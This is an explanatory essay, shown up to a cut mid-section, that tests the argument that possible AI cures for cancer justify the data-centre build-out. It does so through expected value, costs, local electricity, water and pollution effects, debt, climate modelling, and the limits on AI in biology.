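# Do the Expected Benefits of AI, Such as Medical Breakthroughs, Justify Large Spending on Data Centres?

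## What is the argument for the spending, and who makes it?

Technology companies are building very large data centres, which house computer servers, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The projects include chips, power supply and grid connections as well as the buildings, and they use so much money, land and electricity that their backers have to justify them. One of their usual arguments is that enough computing power may let AI cure cancer or other major diseases, and that a benefit of that size would repay even a very expensive bet.

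Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the argument briefly in *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post of September 2025. He wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could work out how to cure cancer, or the same amount might give every student on earth a personal tutor. (Compute means computing power. The industry measures the size of data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electric power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) He argued that a shortage of computing power would force a choice between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." His goal was a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

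Altman did not put a probability on the "maybe" in that passage, or specify how much of the ten gigawatts would work on cancer or for how long. The world's AI data centres already had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in August 2026, according to an estimate in Transformer, an online publication about AI, though presumably most of it does other things. A factory producing a gigawatt a week would deliver ten gigawatts in ten weeks, so the cancer claim, taken literally, is a reason to build for only ten weeks.

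Other heads of AI companies make similar promises, though they do not all have the same thing in mind. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that AI can be used to "cure all disease". According to Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, Hassabis means tools such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and so speeds up the search for drugs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on recursive self-improvement instead: a model trains a better model, and so on, until one of them is capable enough to solve the problem. Amodei's route leans much more heavily on ever-larger general-purpose systems, so AlphaFold's successes are fairly weak evidence for building more gigawatts. Zuckerberg and Chan, in *An update from our founders*, wrote that their research charity Biohub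 once aimed to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that with AI this "may be possible much sooner". (Mark Zuckerberg also runs Meta.)

Amodei has both made the promise and criticised it. In an August 2026 post, partly reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring". He also wrote that most people think it deceptive, though this was his impression rather than a poll finding. He thought that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that Amodei also vowed to avoid empty promises until there were results.

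Three months later Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in a video for investors, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in under a decade. Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called the timetable impossible. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026) that cancer is more than one disease and will take longer to eradicate. Amodei had also dropped a condition from his earlier forecast. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that in an October 2024 essay he had made the timeline depend on powerful AI arriving first.

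US officials have made the promise more bluntly. In December 2025, when Fox News hosts asked Interior Secretary Doug Burgum about reports that data centres were driving up electricity costs, he called the claim "100% false" and predicted that AI would cure cancer and eliminate drudgery, according to Gizmodo's *Software Mogul/Secretary of (checks notes) the Interior Says AI Will Cure Cancer*. The following May, he asked an oil-industry conference what AI would do for an ordinary person and answered, "how about cure cancer?" *Burgum touts AI data centers, calls Iran war 'gift to the world'* (Orledge, 2026) reports that his example was a Mayo Clinic tool that finds early signs of pancreatic cancer in scans. The tool offers a real benefit, but it helps diagnose cancer earlier rather than curing it, and it already exists, so the example does little by itself to show that the country needs more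 data centres.

Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, has been more careful. In October 2025 his department announced a billion-dollar partnership with the chip company AMD to build two AI supercomputers. Wright suggested that the machines could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within "five or eight years" (Reuters interview, quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *The U.S. just bet $1 billion*). This is a good deal less than a cure, but it is easier to check, and for many patients it would be nearly as good.

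Some people apply the same reasoning to climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was asked in October 2024 whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy without missing its conservation targets. TechSpot quotes his reply: "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", and "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Burgum has since argued that "winning the AI arms race" is what will save the planet, according to E&E News' *Burgum*. Unlike the cancer argument, Schmidt's also relies on the claim that the world will miss its targets whatever happens. Even if it does, extra emissions from data centres still matter, because missing a target by more is worse than missing it by less. Elsayed-Ali (2025) reports that emissions have already risen by 48% at Google since 2019 and 29% at Microsoft since 2020, and attributes the increases largely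 to data centres.

Marcus pointed out in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Schmidt's company Bolt now offers data-centre developers land, power and water in West Texas. Altman and Amodei sell the product that the data centres run. These interests are a reason to look elsewhere for estimates of how likely the benefits are, but they don't make the forecasts false, and people who know a technology well often have money in it.

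### The argument in steps

Together, these statements form an argument with four premises and a conclusion. Each is tested under one or more of the later questions.

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. A cure for cancer, or for another major disease, would be a very large benefit. | What odds would a cure need to justify the cost? What happens to expected value when the benefit has no upper limit? |
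| 2. More computing power raises the chance of that benefit. | How much does more computing power raise the chance of a medical breakthrough? |
| 3. The chance multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost. | What does the build-out cost, and who pays? Is the argument a Pascal's mugging? |
| 4. No better use of the same resources exists. | How have earlier large bets on science and infrastructure turned out? |
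| 5. So build. | What if the same technology could also do great harm? Is it better to commit now or to build in stages? |

(Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs the price.)

Hardly anybody disputes premise 1, although the size of the benefit depends on what "cure" means. Demsas asks whether it means that the disease never returns, or that after five years a patient is as likely to be alive as anyone else. Premise 2 is plausible in its weak form, since more computing power probably helps at least a little. But premise 3 could still be false, because the increase in the chance of a cure could be as small as one part in a billion. The public statements above assert the first two premises, but none gives the probability needed to check the third.

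Altman's post does touch on premise 4, where it treats curing cancer and tutoring as competing uses of computing power. He proposes building enough for both. That would remove the competition, but it would require more money, electricity and engineers' time, which also have other uses.

### Expected value and three corrections to it

Premise 3 is a claim about expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a research project costs $10 million. It has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a treatment worth $2 billion, and otherwise it produces nothing. Its expected value is

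0.01 × $2 billion + 0.99 × $0 = $20 million,

which is twice what it costs. The project will almost certainly fail, and it is still worth funding, at least for a funder who can afford to lose the money and has many such projects. This is the real strength of the case for the build-out. Pointing out that AI will probably not cure cancer does not refute it.

The most common mistake in this calculation is to use the wrong probability. Suppose other teams have a 5% chance of finding the same treatment without the project, and the project raises the chance to 6%. The project should be credited only with its added chance, the rise in probability that the spending causes. Here that is one percentage point, which at $2 billion for the treatment is worth $20 million. An advocate who multiplies $2 billion by the full 6% gets $120 million, six times too much. If the project raises the chance only to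 5.2%, it is worth $4 million, and the funder should not pay for it. The same distinction applies to data centres, because someone can firmly believe that AI will help to cure cancer and still doubt that these additional gigawatts will.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resources. If spending $10 million on collecting patient records would raise the chance of the treatment by 1.5 points, for an expected value of $30 million, the original project would be the wrong choice even though it returns double its cost. Cancer research faces a similar choice. Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded programme in precision oncology (matching treatments to individual tumours), told Roytburg that cancer research is short of data and that the country should invest as heavily in capturing and linking the data as in computing power. His disagreement is over how to divide the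 money, and he expects AI to make "a massive dent" in cancer within eight years.

Discounting adjusts for the fact that a benefit usually counts for less today if it arrives later, partly because money invested elsewhere would have grown in the meantime. Discounting at a rate of *r* a year means dividing the benefit by (1 + *r*) once for each year of waiting. If the project's treatment would take 20 years to arrive, the expected $20 million shrinks to about $11 million at 3% a year, which is just above the cost. At 5% it shrinks to about $7.5 million, which is below the cost. Two people who agree on every fact about the project could therefore reach opposite decisions because they use different discount rates.

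With all of these in place, premise 3 becomes

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* > *C*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of the breakthrough with and without the spending, *B* is the benefit, *t* the number of years until it arrives and *C* the cost. Premise 4 then asks whether some other use of *C* would do better.

Economists disagree about whether to discount future lives as they discount money, since a person who dies of cancer in 2046 loses as much as a person who dies today. Even if a cure would come anyway, computing power might bring it forward. Transformer puts cancer deaths at more than 188,000 a week, or nearly 10 million a year, so getting a cure even one year sooner could matter a great deal. In *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, Singh (2026) recounts that Amodei spoke about a treatment that came too late for his father. Emma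 Pierson, a Berkeley professor whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as writing that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting let people approach AI more carefully. She accepts that delay does harm, and that she would bear some of it, but she thinks haste does harm too.

### Justified to whom?

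"Justify" can refer to three different decisions, and an argument that settles one may be beside the point for another.

Investors ask whether the spending will earn a good return at an acceptable risk. Companies mostly answer with expected revenue, which reflects the benefit of an avoided death only if somebody pays for it. In the same post as his line about cancer, Altman calls more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* makes a similar point about Anthropic, which cannot sell its product without the capacity to run it. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%, to justify a $965 billion valuation.

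The pitch to investors does include medicine, but as a line of business. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) describes curing disease as the company's plan for sustaining growth and generating profits. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) gives another motive, which is that moving into the life sciences might improve the industry's reputation when many Americans oppose new data centres. Lloyd Price, a partner at a firm that advises on digital-health mergers, called the move "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play".

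Governments decide whether to help data centres through subsidies, permits, grid access or public land. Burgum has called for faster federal permits to meet AI's demand for energy (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Boom Will Reshape U.S. Energy Demand, Interior Secretary Says*, 2026). Groetzinger's *Data Center Doug wants to "manufacture intelligence" on your public lands* (2026), written for a conservation group that opposes Burgum, reports that he is now putting data centres on public land. Some decisions are local. On the day of Burgum's Fox News interview, one of the hosts told viewers that people in Chandler, Arizona, were about to vote on a data centre.

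If a company would build the same data centre without a government subsidy, the subsidy does not raise the chance of a cure, however likely that cure may be. If the subsidy does lead to more building, the government still has to ask whether the money would do more good if spent on research grants or hospital data systems.

The third decision is a judgement about society as a whole, so it counts every benefit and cost, no matter who receives or bears it. Society's answer can be more or less favourable than the investor's. Patients may gain far more from a drug than its maker can charge for it, while people living near a data centre may pay higher electricity bills that never appear in the company's accounts. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026), acknowledges that AI has "unusually large externalities, both positive and negative", meaning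 effects on people outside the deal, and that managing them well is partly in tension with a for-profit company's incentives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must by law balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. That duty binds one company and does not specify how much weight each side should get.

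So the medical argument matters most for governments' decisions and for judging whether the spending benefits society. Investors can make a case, good or bad, on sales alone. Even for society, many modest uses might justify the spending without a cure. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a debate that Demsas describes, observed that ordinary business software will never cure cancer but is still worth having, because small improvements add up. Demsas replied that AI carries greater risks than other technologies and so has to offer greater rewards. If Demsas is right, modest uses are not enough, and whether the spending is worth it depends heavily on how large and how likely the medical benefit is.

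## What does the build-out cost, and who pays?

Premise 3 compares the chance of a cure with a cost. The cost is easier to measure because listed companies must publish their spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totalled the spending plans they gave with those results at $720–740 billion for the year.

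| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

These totals somewhat overstate spending on AI. Amazon's includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (2026), and Meta's includes repayments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Some of the increases also reflect higher prices rather than more computing power. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to its chief executive, Andy Jassy. Microsoft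 has since cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because other firms were late in delivering capacity to it.

The companies can no longer pay for all this from the cash their businesses generate. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion in the quarter, or 121% of its operating cash flow, and sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion over the past year (Newsroom America, 2026, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*). Amazon still expects to spend "significantly" more in 2027, according to a Chinese report of its earnings call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

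Forecasts for later years are much larger and much less reliable. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, a larger share than the railway or telecoms booms took. The paper's March draft put the total at $8.2 trillion, so the forecast grew by a quarter in six months. The March draft also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $2.9 trillion for 2025–2028, and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites a McKinsey estimate of nearly $7 trillion. These forecasts cover different years and places, so averaging them would be meaningless.

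### The price of a gigawatt

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, based on a 200-megawatt campus costing $8.2 billion. The breakdown below shows the smaller campus's component costs multiplied by five. The lifetimes come from ARPU, a trade newsletter.

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Typical life |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $28 billion | 4–5 years |
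| Building, with its cooling and electrical equipment | $11 billion | 20 years for the shell, 10–15 for the equipment |
| Substations, transmission and grid connection | $2 billion | about 20 years |

At that price, the ten gigawatts in Altman's blog post would cost about $410 billion, and producing a gigawatt a week, as he proposes, would cost more than $2 trillion a year. Other estimates are lower. A breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, summarised in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, implies a little over $30 billion per gigawatt.

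Two-thirds of the money goes on equipment that the owner will have to replace within about five years. A purchase price therefore understates what it costs to keep a data centre at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a model that turns the purchase price into a yearly cost by spreading each part over its life and adding a return on capital, energy, maintenance and staff. The result is about $8.5 billion a year for one gigawatt. If the chips last only three years the figure rises to $13 billion, and if they last seven it falls to $7 billion. (Epoch AI's gigawatt counts only the power for the computing equipment, while Van Nieuwerburgh's includes cooling, so Epoch AI's facility is slightly bigger.)

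Nobody knows which of those lifetimes is right. An old chip may still run well but earn very little, because a newer one does the same work with less electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that buyers and sellers usually agree rental prices for AI chips privately, and that lenders have no good reference for what a used chip will be worth. Assuming a three-year life instead of a seven-year one adds about $60 billion a year to the cost of ten gigawatts.

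### Resources used and money moved

The cost of a data centre to society is its opportunity cost, which includes the other things that chip factories could have made. A payment from one person to another is a transfer, which matters a great deal to both of them but uses up no resources by itself. Adding it to the cost of construction would count the same cost twice.

Tax breaks for data centres mostly transfer money from the public to the companies that receive them. Epoch AI's model sets sales tax at zero because most American states exempt data-centre equipment. A 6% tax on the $28 billion of equipment in each gigawatt of capacity would raise about $1.7 billion. Under an exemption, other taxpayers have to make up that money or go without the services it would have funded. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the state's exemption cost it $928 million in revenue in the 2023 financial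 year. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research by Gargano and Giacoletti showing that such subsidies influence where companies build, so a state may be paying only to attract a data centre that would otherwise have gone to another state. A tax break makes society as a whole poorer if it leads a company to build something worth less than it costs, or if the taxes that replace the lost revenue discourage useful work.

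Some of the $41 billion is a transfer too. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, has in recent years kept roughly 70 cents or more of each dollar of sales after production costs. Part of that pays for research, and the rest goes to shareholders. The rise in memory-chip prices behind Amazon's bigger budget similarly moves money from Amazon to memory makers, who also earn more from everyone who buys a phone or a laptop. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), confirms that prices have climbed in the industries that supply data centres. But a high price can also reflect a real opportunity cost if the chips have other valuable uses.

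### Does the construction itself help the economy?

Officials often count the construction boom as a benefit in its own right. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates its effect on GDP using the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. The country now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. The part of this spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman estimates that this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock-market boom, which makes people richer and so more willing to spend.

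The estimated effect is small mainly because Furman assumes that companies import 75% of the extra equipment. An imported server counts as investment but is then subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) had also found in January that the contribution to growth shrinks once imports are subtracted.

Columbia Business School quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as saying, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." But in Furman's model, ending the boom and erasing the stock gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year, well short of a recession. Furman's method seems better suited to the question because it allows for what people and the central bank would have done without the boom, though Furman stresses that it is only one model. It also leaves out any productivity gains. Furman describes the signs of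 such gains so far as "debatable and not large", and Carollo and colleagues also find small effects.

The build-out can be expensive even if it adds little to GDP, because Americans still have to pay for imported servers by exporting more or by borrowing and selling assets abroad. When the economy is near full employment, as Furman says it is, much of the labour also has to come from other work. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction is down 22% in a year. One would expect such declines if data centres were competing for workers and credit, though data centres may not have caused all of them. Even a large boost to GDP wouldn't prove the build-out worthwhile, since GDP counts money spent on a useless building in the same way as money spent on a hospital, so the case for it has to rest on what the data centres do once they are running.

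### Electricity bills, water and air

People who live near a data centre, or share a grid with one, never agreed to the project. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) describes the opposition to new projects as heated. Electricity is a large part of the reason. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus running continuously uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes. All the data centres he projects would together use roughly as much as every home in the country.

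Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills because their demand pushes up wholesale prices when supply cannot keep up, and because utilities may spread the cost of new lines and substations over all their customers. Based on Epoch AI's inputs, electricity costs a one-gigawatt facility about $590 million a year, only 7% of its total cost. A company with customers waiting will therefore pay much more for power rather than give up a project, but a household on a tight budget can't afford such an increase.

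The clearest estimate comes from PJM, which runs the grid serving 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available and passes the cost on to customers. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that current and expected data-centre demand had added $9.3 billion to those payments for 2025–26. That figure contradicts Burgum's denial on Fox News, at least for that region and year.

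There is also good evidence that new demand can limit price rises. Much of an electricity bill covers wires and power stations whose cost hardly changes with use, and a large new customer can share that cost. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that the states where demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises. Their data end in 2024, before most of the present boom, and the grid may no longer have the spare capacity it had then. Whether a data centre raises or lowers its neighbours' bills probably depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has and who pays for the upgrades.

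People who think criticism of data centres is overblown have their strongest case on water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023. The country withdraws more than that from its rivers and aquifers every two hours, based on US Geological Survey figures for 2015. The writer Andy Masley has used such comparisons to argue that the alarm over AI's water use is badly exaggerated, and nationally he seems to be right. But the laboratory also estimated that power stations used about twelve times as much water to supply the data centres with electricity. National comparisons are also of little use in judging the effect on a dry county's wells, which depends on how much water a facility takes, from which source, and in which months.

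Powering a data centre can add to local air pollution. In south-west Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre before the grid could supply it. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, counted 35 turbines from the air and said they had no permits. It estimated they could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, and in July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines.

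The turbines' effect on air quality is disputed. Tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but the Law Center objected that they left out ozone. Using satellite data, University of Tennessee researchers working with *Time* magazine found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79% since Colossus opened. That figure doesn't show how much more of the gas residents breathed, because it tracks peaks rather than averages and satellites measure the whole column of air, not just the air near the ground. The evidence for a local health risk is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of illnesses.

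### Losses that could spread through debt

Investors who lose money on a data centre have mostly chosen to take that risk. Losses can also affect other people when the money is borrowed and the lenders are hard to trace. Meta's Hyperion project, for example, has a capacity of about two gigawatts and costs roughly $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a firm that lends and invests outside the public markets, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Debt therefore funds about 90% of the project, a far higher share than in Meta's own accounts.

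Meta will rent the site on a series of four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and can leave when any of them ends. If it does, the venture sells that part of the site and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed price. So Meta will owe either more rent or, possibly, a large payment, but accounting rules let it leave both off its balance sheet for now. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the arrangement costs over $5 billion in extra interest, which Meta accepts to keep its reported debt low. He cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the large technology companies have $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of them off their balance sheets.

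Losses could spread because the same few firms back many of the loans. If demand for AI fell, model developers might stop paying cloud companies, which could then move work from rented sites to their own. Banks, credit funds and buyers of repackaged loans would then take losses on buildings designed for a single kind of tenant. They might respond by lending less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and some of the savings at risk could belong to people unaware of projects such as Hyperion. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is premature to call this a systemic risk. The largest tenants are still very profitable, and the guarantees protect lenders as long as Meta can honour them. The risk of losses spreading is a stronger reason to make the commitments public than to count a financial crisis among the expected costs.

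### What AI does to the climate

An economic model of climate change now provides a better test of Schmidt's bet on AI to solve climate change than company emissions figures do. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, August 2026) adds AI to DICE, a well-known integrated assessment model. In such models, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming destroys some of the production. In the paper's version, AI speeds up innovation, automates work, uses carbon-intensive equipment, cuts some emissions elsewhere and helps people adapt to a hotter world.

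The analysis has two main scenarios. In one, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. In the other, AI sets off something like a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%. The results below assume that climate policy stays weak.

| | Like earlier information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
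|---|---|---|
| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Climate loss due to AI, as a permanent cut in consumption | 1.59% | 23.24% |
| Share of AI's economic gains cancelled by climate costs | about one-fifth | about one-quarter |
| The same share with the best carbon tax | 3.64% | 1.14% |

AI makes climate change worse in both scenarios, so Schmidt's bet fails as he stated it. For AI to offset its own emissions under weak climate policy, its direct applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by around 28% in the first scenario and 90% in the second. But AI's economic gains are several times larger than its climate damage in both. On these results, someone who cares only about total consumption should want both AI and a carbon tax. The tax also raises the optimal level of AI investment, because an economy with less climate damage gains more from AI.

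The scenarios assume the economic gains rather than predict them. Ye and colleagues based the gains in the first scenario on published estimates and those in the second on an analogy with past industrial revolutions. They also assume that AI can eventually prevent a large part of climate damage, and that its applications will cut global emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035. The results are most sensitive to how damage from warming changes as output grows, which nobody knows well. The model measures welfare by consumption, so a cure for cancer would count only through its effect on output. It also has only one representative household, so it can't show whether the people who gain from AI are the people harmed by warming.

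### Are the costs certain?

The costs of the build-out are less certain than some sceptics suggest when they contrast them with speculative benefits. Companies haven't yet spent most of the trillions in the forecasts, and they won't spend all of it. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of blocked American projects and $46 billion of delayed ones between May 2024 and March 2025. Shortages of chips or grid connections may stop others. A cancelled project costs far less than a finished one, but if a utility has already built power lines for it, that money has still been spent.

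Data centres can earn money before AI produces a cure. Amazon (2026) reported cloud revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, up 39.3%, and Jassy said that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. Not all of that revenue comes from AI. Still, if business customers pay for most of a data centre, it makes no sense to count the whole $41 billion per gigawatt as the cost of trying to cure cancer. The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting what customers pay for other uses and what the owner can recover by selling assets. That remainder could be zero for a data centre that makes a profit on ordinary work and does no serious harm to bystanders.

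The remainder could also be very large. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. These aren't necessarily all for data centres, but a company with obligations on that scale cannot simply stop spending if the outlook worsens. A fall in demand for AI would also put many used chips on the market at once, lowering their value when their owners most need to sell them. A builder's losses are therefore uncertain but could be heavy, and the pollution from turbines that have already run cannot be undone.

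### When the total is positive and some people still lose

Suppose that each year a data centre brings its owners and their customers $100 million more than it costs them, but leaves 10,000 neighbours $2,000 worse off each through higher bills and dirtier air. The neighbours lose $20 million in total and society comes out $80 million ahead, so the project passes the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, the usual test in cost-benefit analysis. A project passes if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay them anything.

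The standard defence of approving every project whose total benefits exceed its costs is that nearly everyone will be richer in the end, since people who lose from one project will gain from others. This is reasonable when gains and losses fall more or less at random, but much weaker when the same districts keep getting the power plants. Dollar totals can also mislead. A poor family will pay less than a rich one to avoid the same smoke because it has less money, so the total gives less weight to its health.

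The chance of a cure for cancer doesn't compensate people for living next to a data centre's turbines, because people elsewhere get the same chance without that burden. An advocate might answer that the neighbours would benefit too. If AI does cure cancer, a family in Memphis stands to gain as much from it as a shareholder in California, perhaps more. But that family bears the burden now and for certain, while the cure may never come, may arrive too late, or may be too expensive for them.

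Compensation often costs little compared with the projects. In the example, the winners would still have $80 million after paying every neighbour in full. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved terms under which large new data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Such terms protect other customers if a project fails, and a company's willingness to accept them indicates how confident it is in the project. If a developer says it could not afford to compensate its neighbours for the harm it does, that is some evidence that the project's benefits do not exceed its total costs.

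## How much does more computing power raise the chance of a medical breakthrough?

The medical benefit of building more data centres depends on premise 2, that more computing power raises the chance of a cure. For that to happen, the data centres have to produce more capable models, the models have to produce good ideas and molecules, and those have to pass laboratory tests, human trials and a regulator's review before patients can get them.

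| Step | What more computing power changes | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | Developers can train larger models and run more copies for longer | Training data, better methods, skilled researchers |
| Hypotheses and molecules | Models can propose and screen many more | Measurements of how diseases work |
| Laboratory tests | Models can choose better experiments and simulate a few of them | Laboratory space, and how fast cells and animals grow |
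| Human trials | Models can help choose candidates, doses and patients | Recruiting patients, and waiting for the disease to run its course |
| Approval | Companies and regulators can prepare and check documents faster | Law, and what evidence regulators will accept |
| Access | Very little | Price, insurance, doctors and hospitals |

Computing power has its clearest effect on model ability. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that a standard measure of a language model's error falls by about 11% each time computing power rises tenfold. OpenAI later saw a similar pattern when it built a protein model with the biotech company Retro Biosciences, as larger models trained on more data improved predictably. But OpenAI warned that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether a better score makes a model more useful in the real world.

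### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can make a major advance in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which drug designers want to know because it determines what the protein can stick to. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's predicted shapes for nearly every human protein, and the work later earned a share of a Nobel Prize.

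Predicting the shapes of proteins suited AI unusually well, as Transformer explains. Biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a standard format, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 of them. The program always had to produce the same kind of answer, a position in space for each part of the protein chain. Scientists could also check the answers through CASP, a competition held every two years. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured but not published, so nobody can tune a program to the results. AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020.

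Training AlphaFold took very little computing power by today's standards. DeepMind said at the time that it took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics chips. Allowing a generous kilowatt per chip, that hardware drew at most 0.2 megawatts, or one five-thousandth of a gigawatt. This excludes the experiments that led to the final version and the later work of predicting millions of structures. AlphaFold is therefore at least as good an argument for spending on biological data as for spending on data centres.

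Cancer is a much worse fit for AI. The word covers more than 200 diseases, which affect different cells and different parts of the body. Cancer research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, and researchers may want a model to find anything from a small molecule to a living cell therapy. Doctors then have to treat patients and wait to see whether it works.

Even collecting the data is hard. A biopsy captures a tumour's cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cells as they become resistant to a drug. They can watch a tumour grow in a dish, but the dish has no immune system and no other organs for the cancer to spread to. Better analysis of existing records won't fill the gap either. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, wrote of his field's old records that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up and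 categorize it".

Jory Bell, who leads AI-driven biology investments at the venture firm Playground Global, told Transformer that he now favours companies that work where no dataset exists and have found a way to create one. Robots could help create these datasets, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, said that they still struggle with most laboratory work because it involves many small decisions based on faint signals. Longevity research has a limit that is even harder to overcome, because testing whether a treatment makes monkeys live longer means waiting until they die.

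### The case for expecting much more

Amodei makes the fullest argument on the other side in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay in which he made his timetable depend on powerful AI. He defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. To consider what such a model would add, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot, and extra intelligence likewise helps only when a project is short of it.

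Amodei accepts most of the obstacles above, and expects slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of the body to limit AI at first. But he thinks biologists are wrong to picture AI as a tool for analysing data that others have collected. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs the people or robots who run them, and invents new ways to measure things, so it could work on getting better data where existing data is poor.

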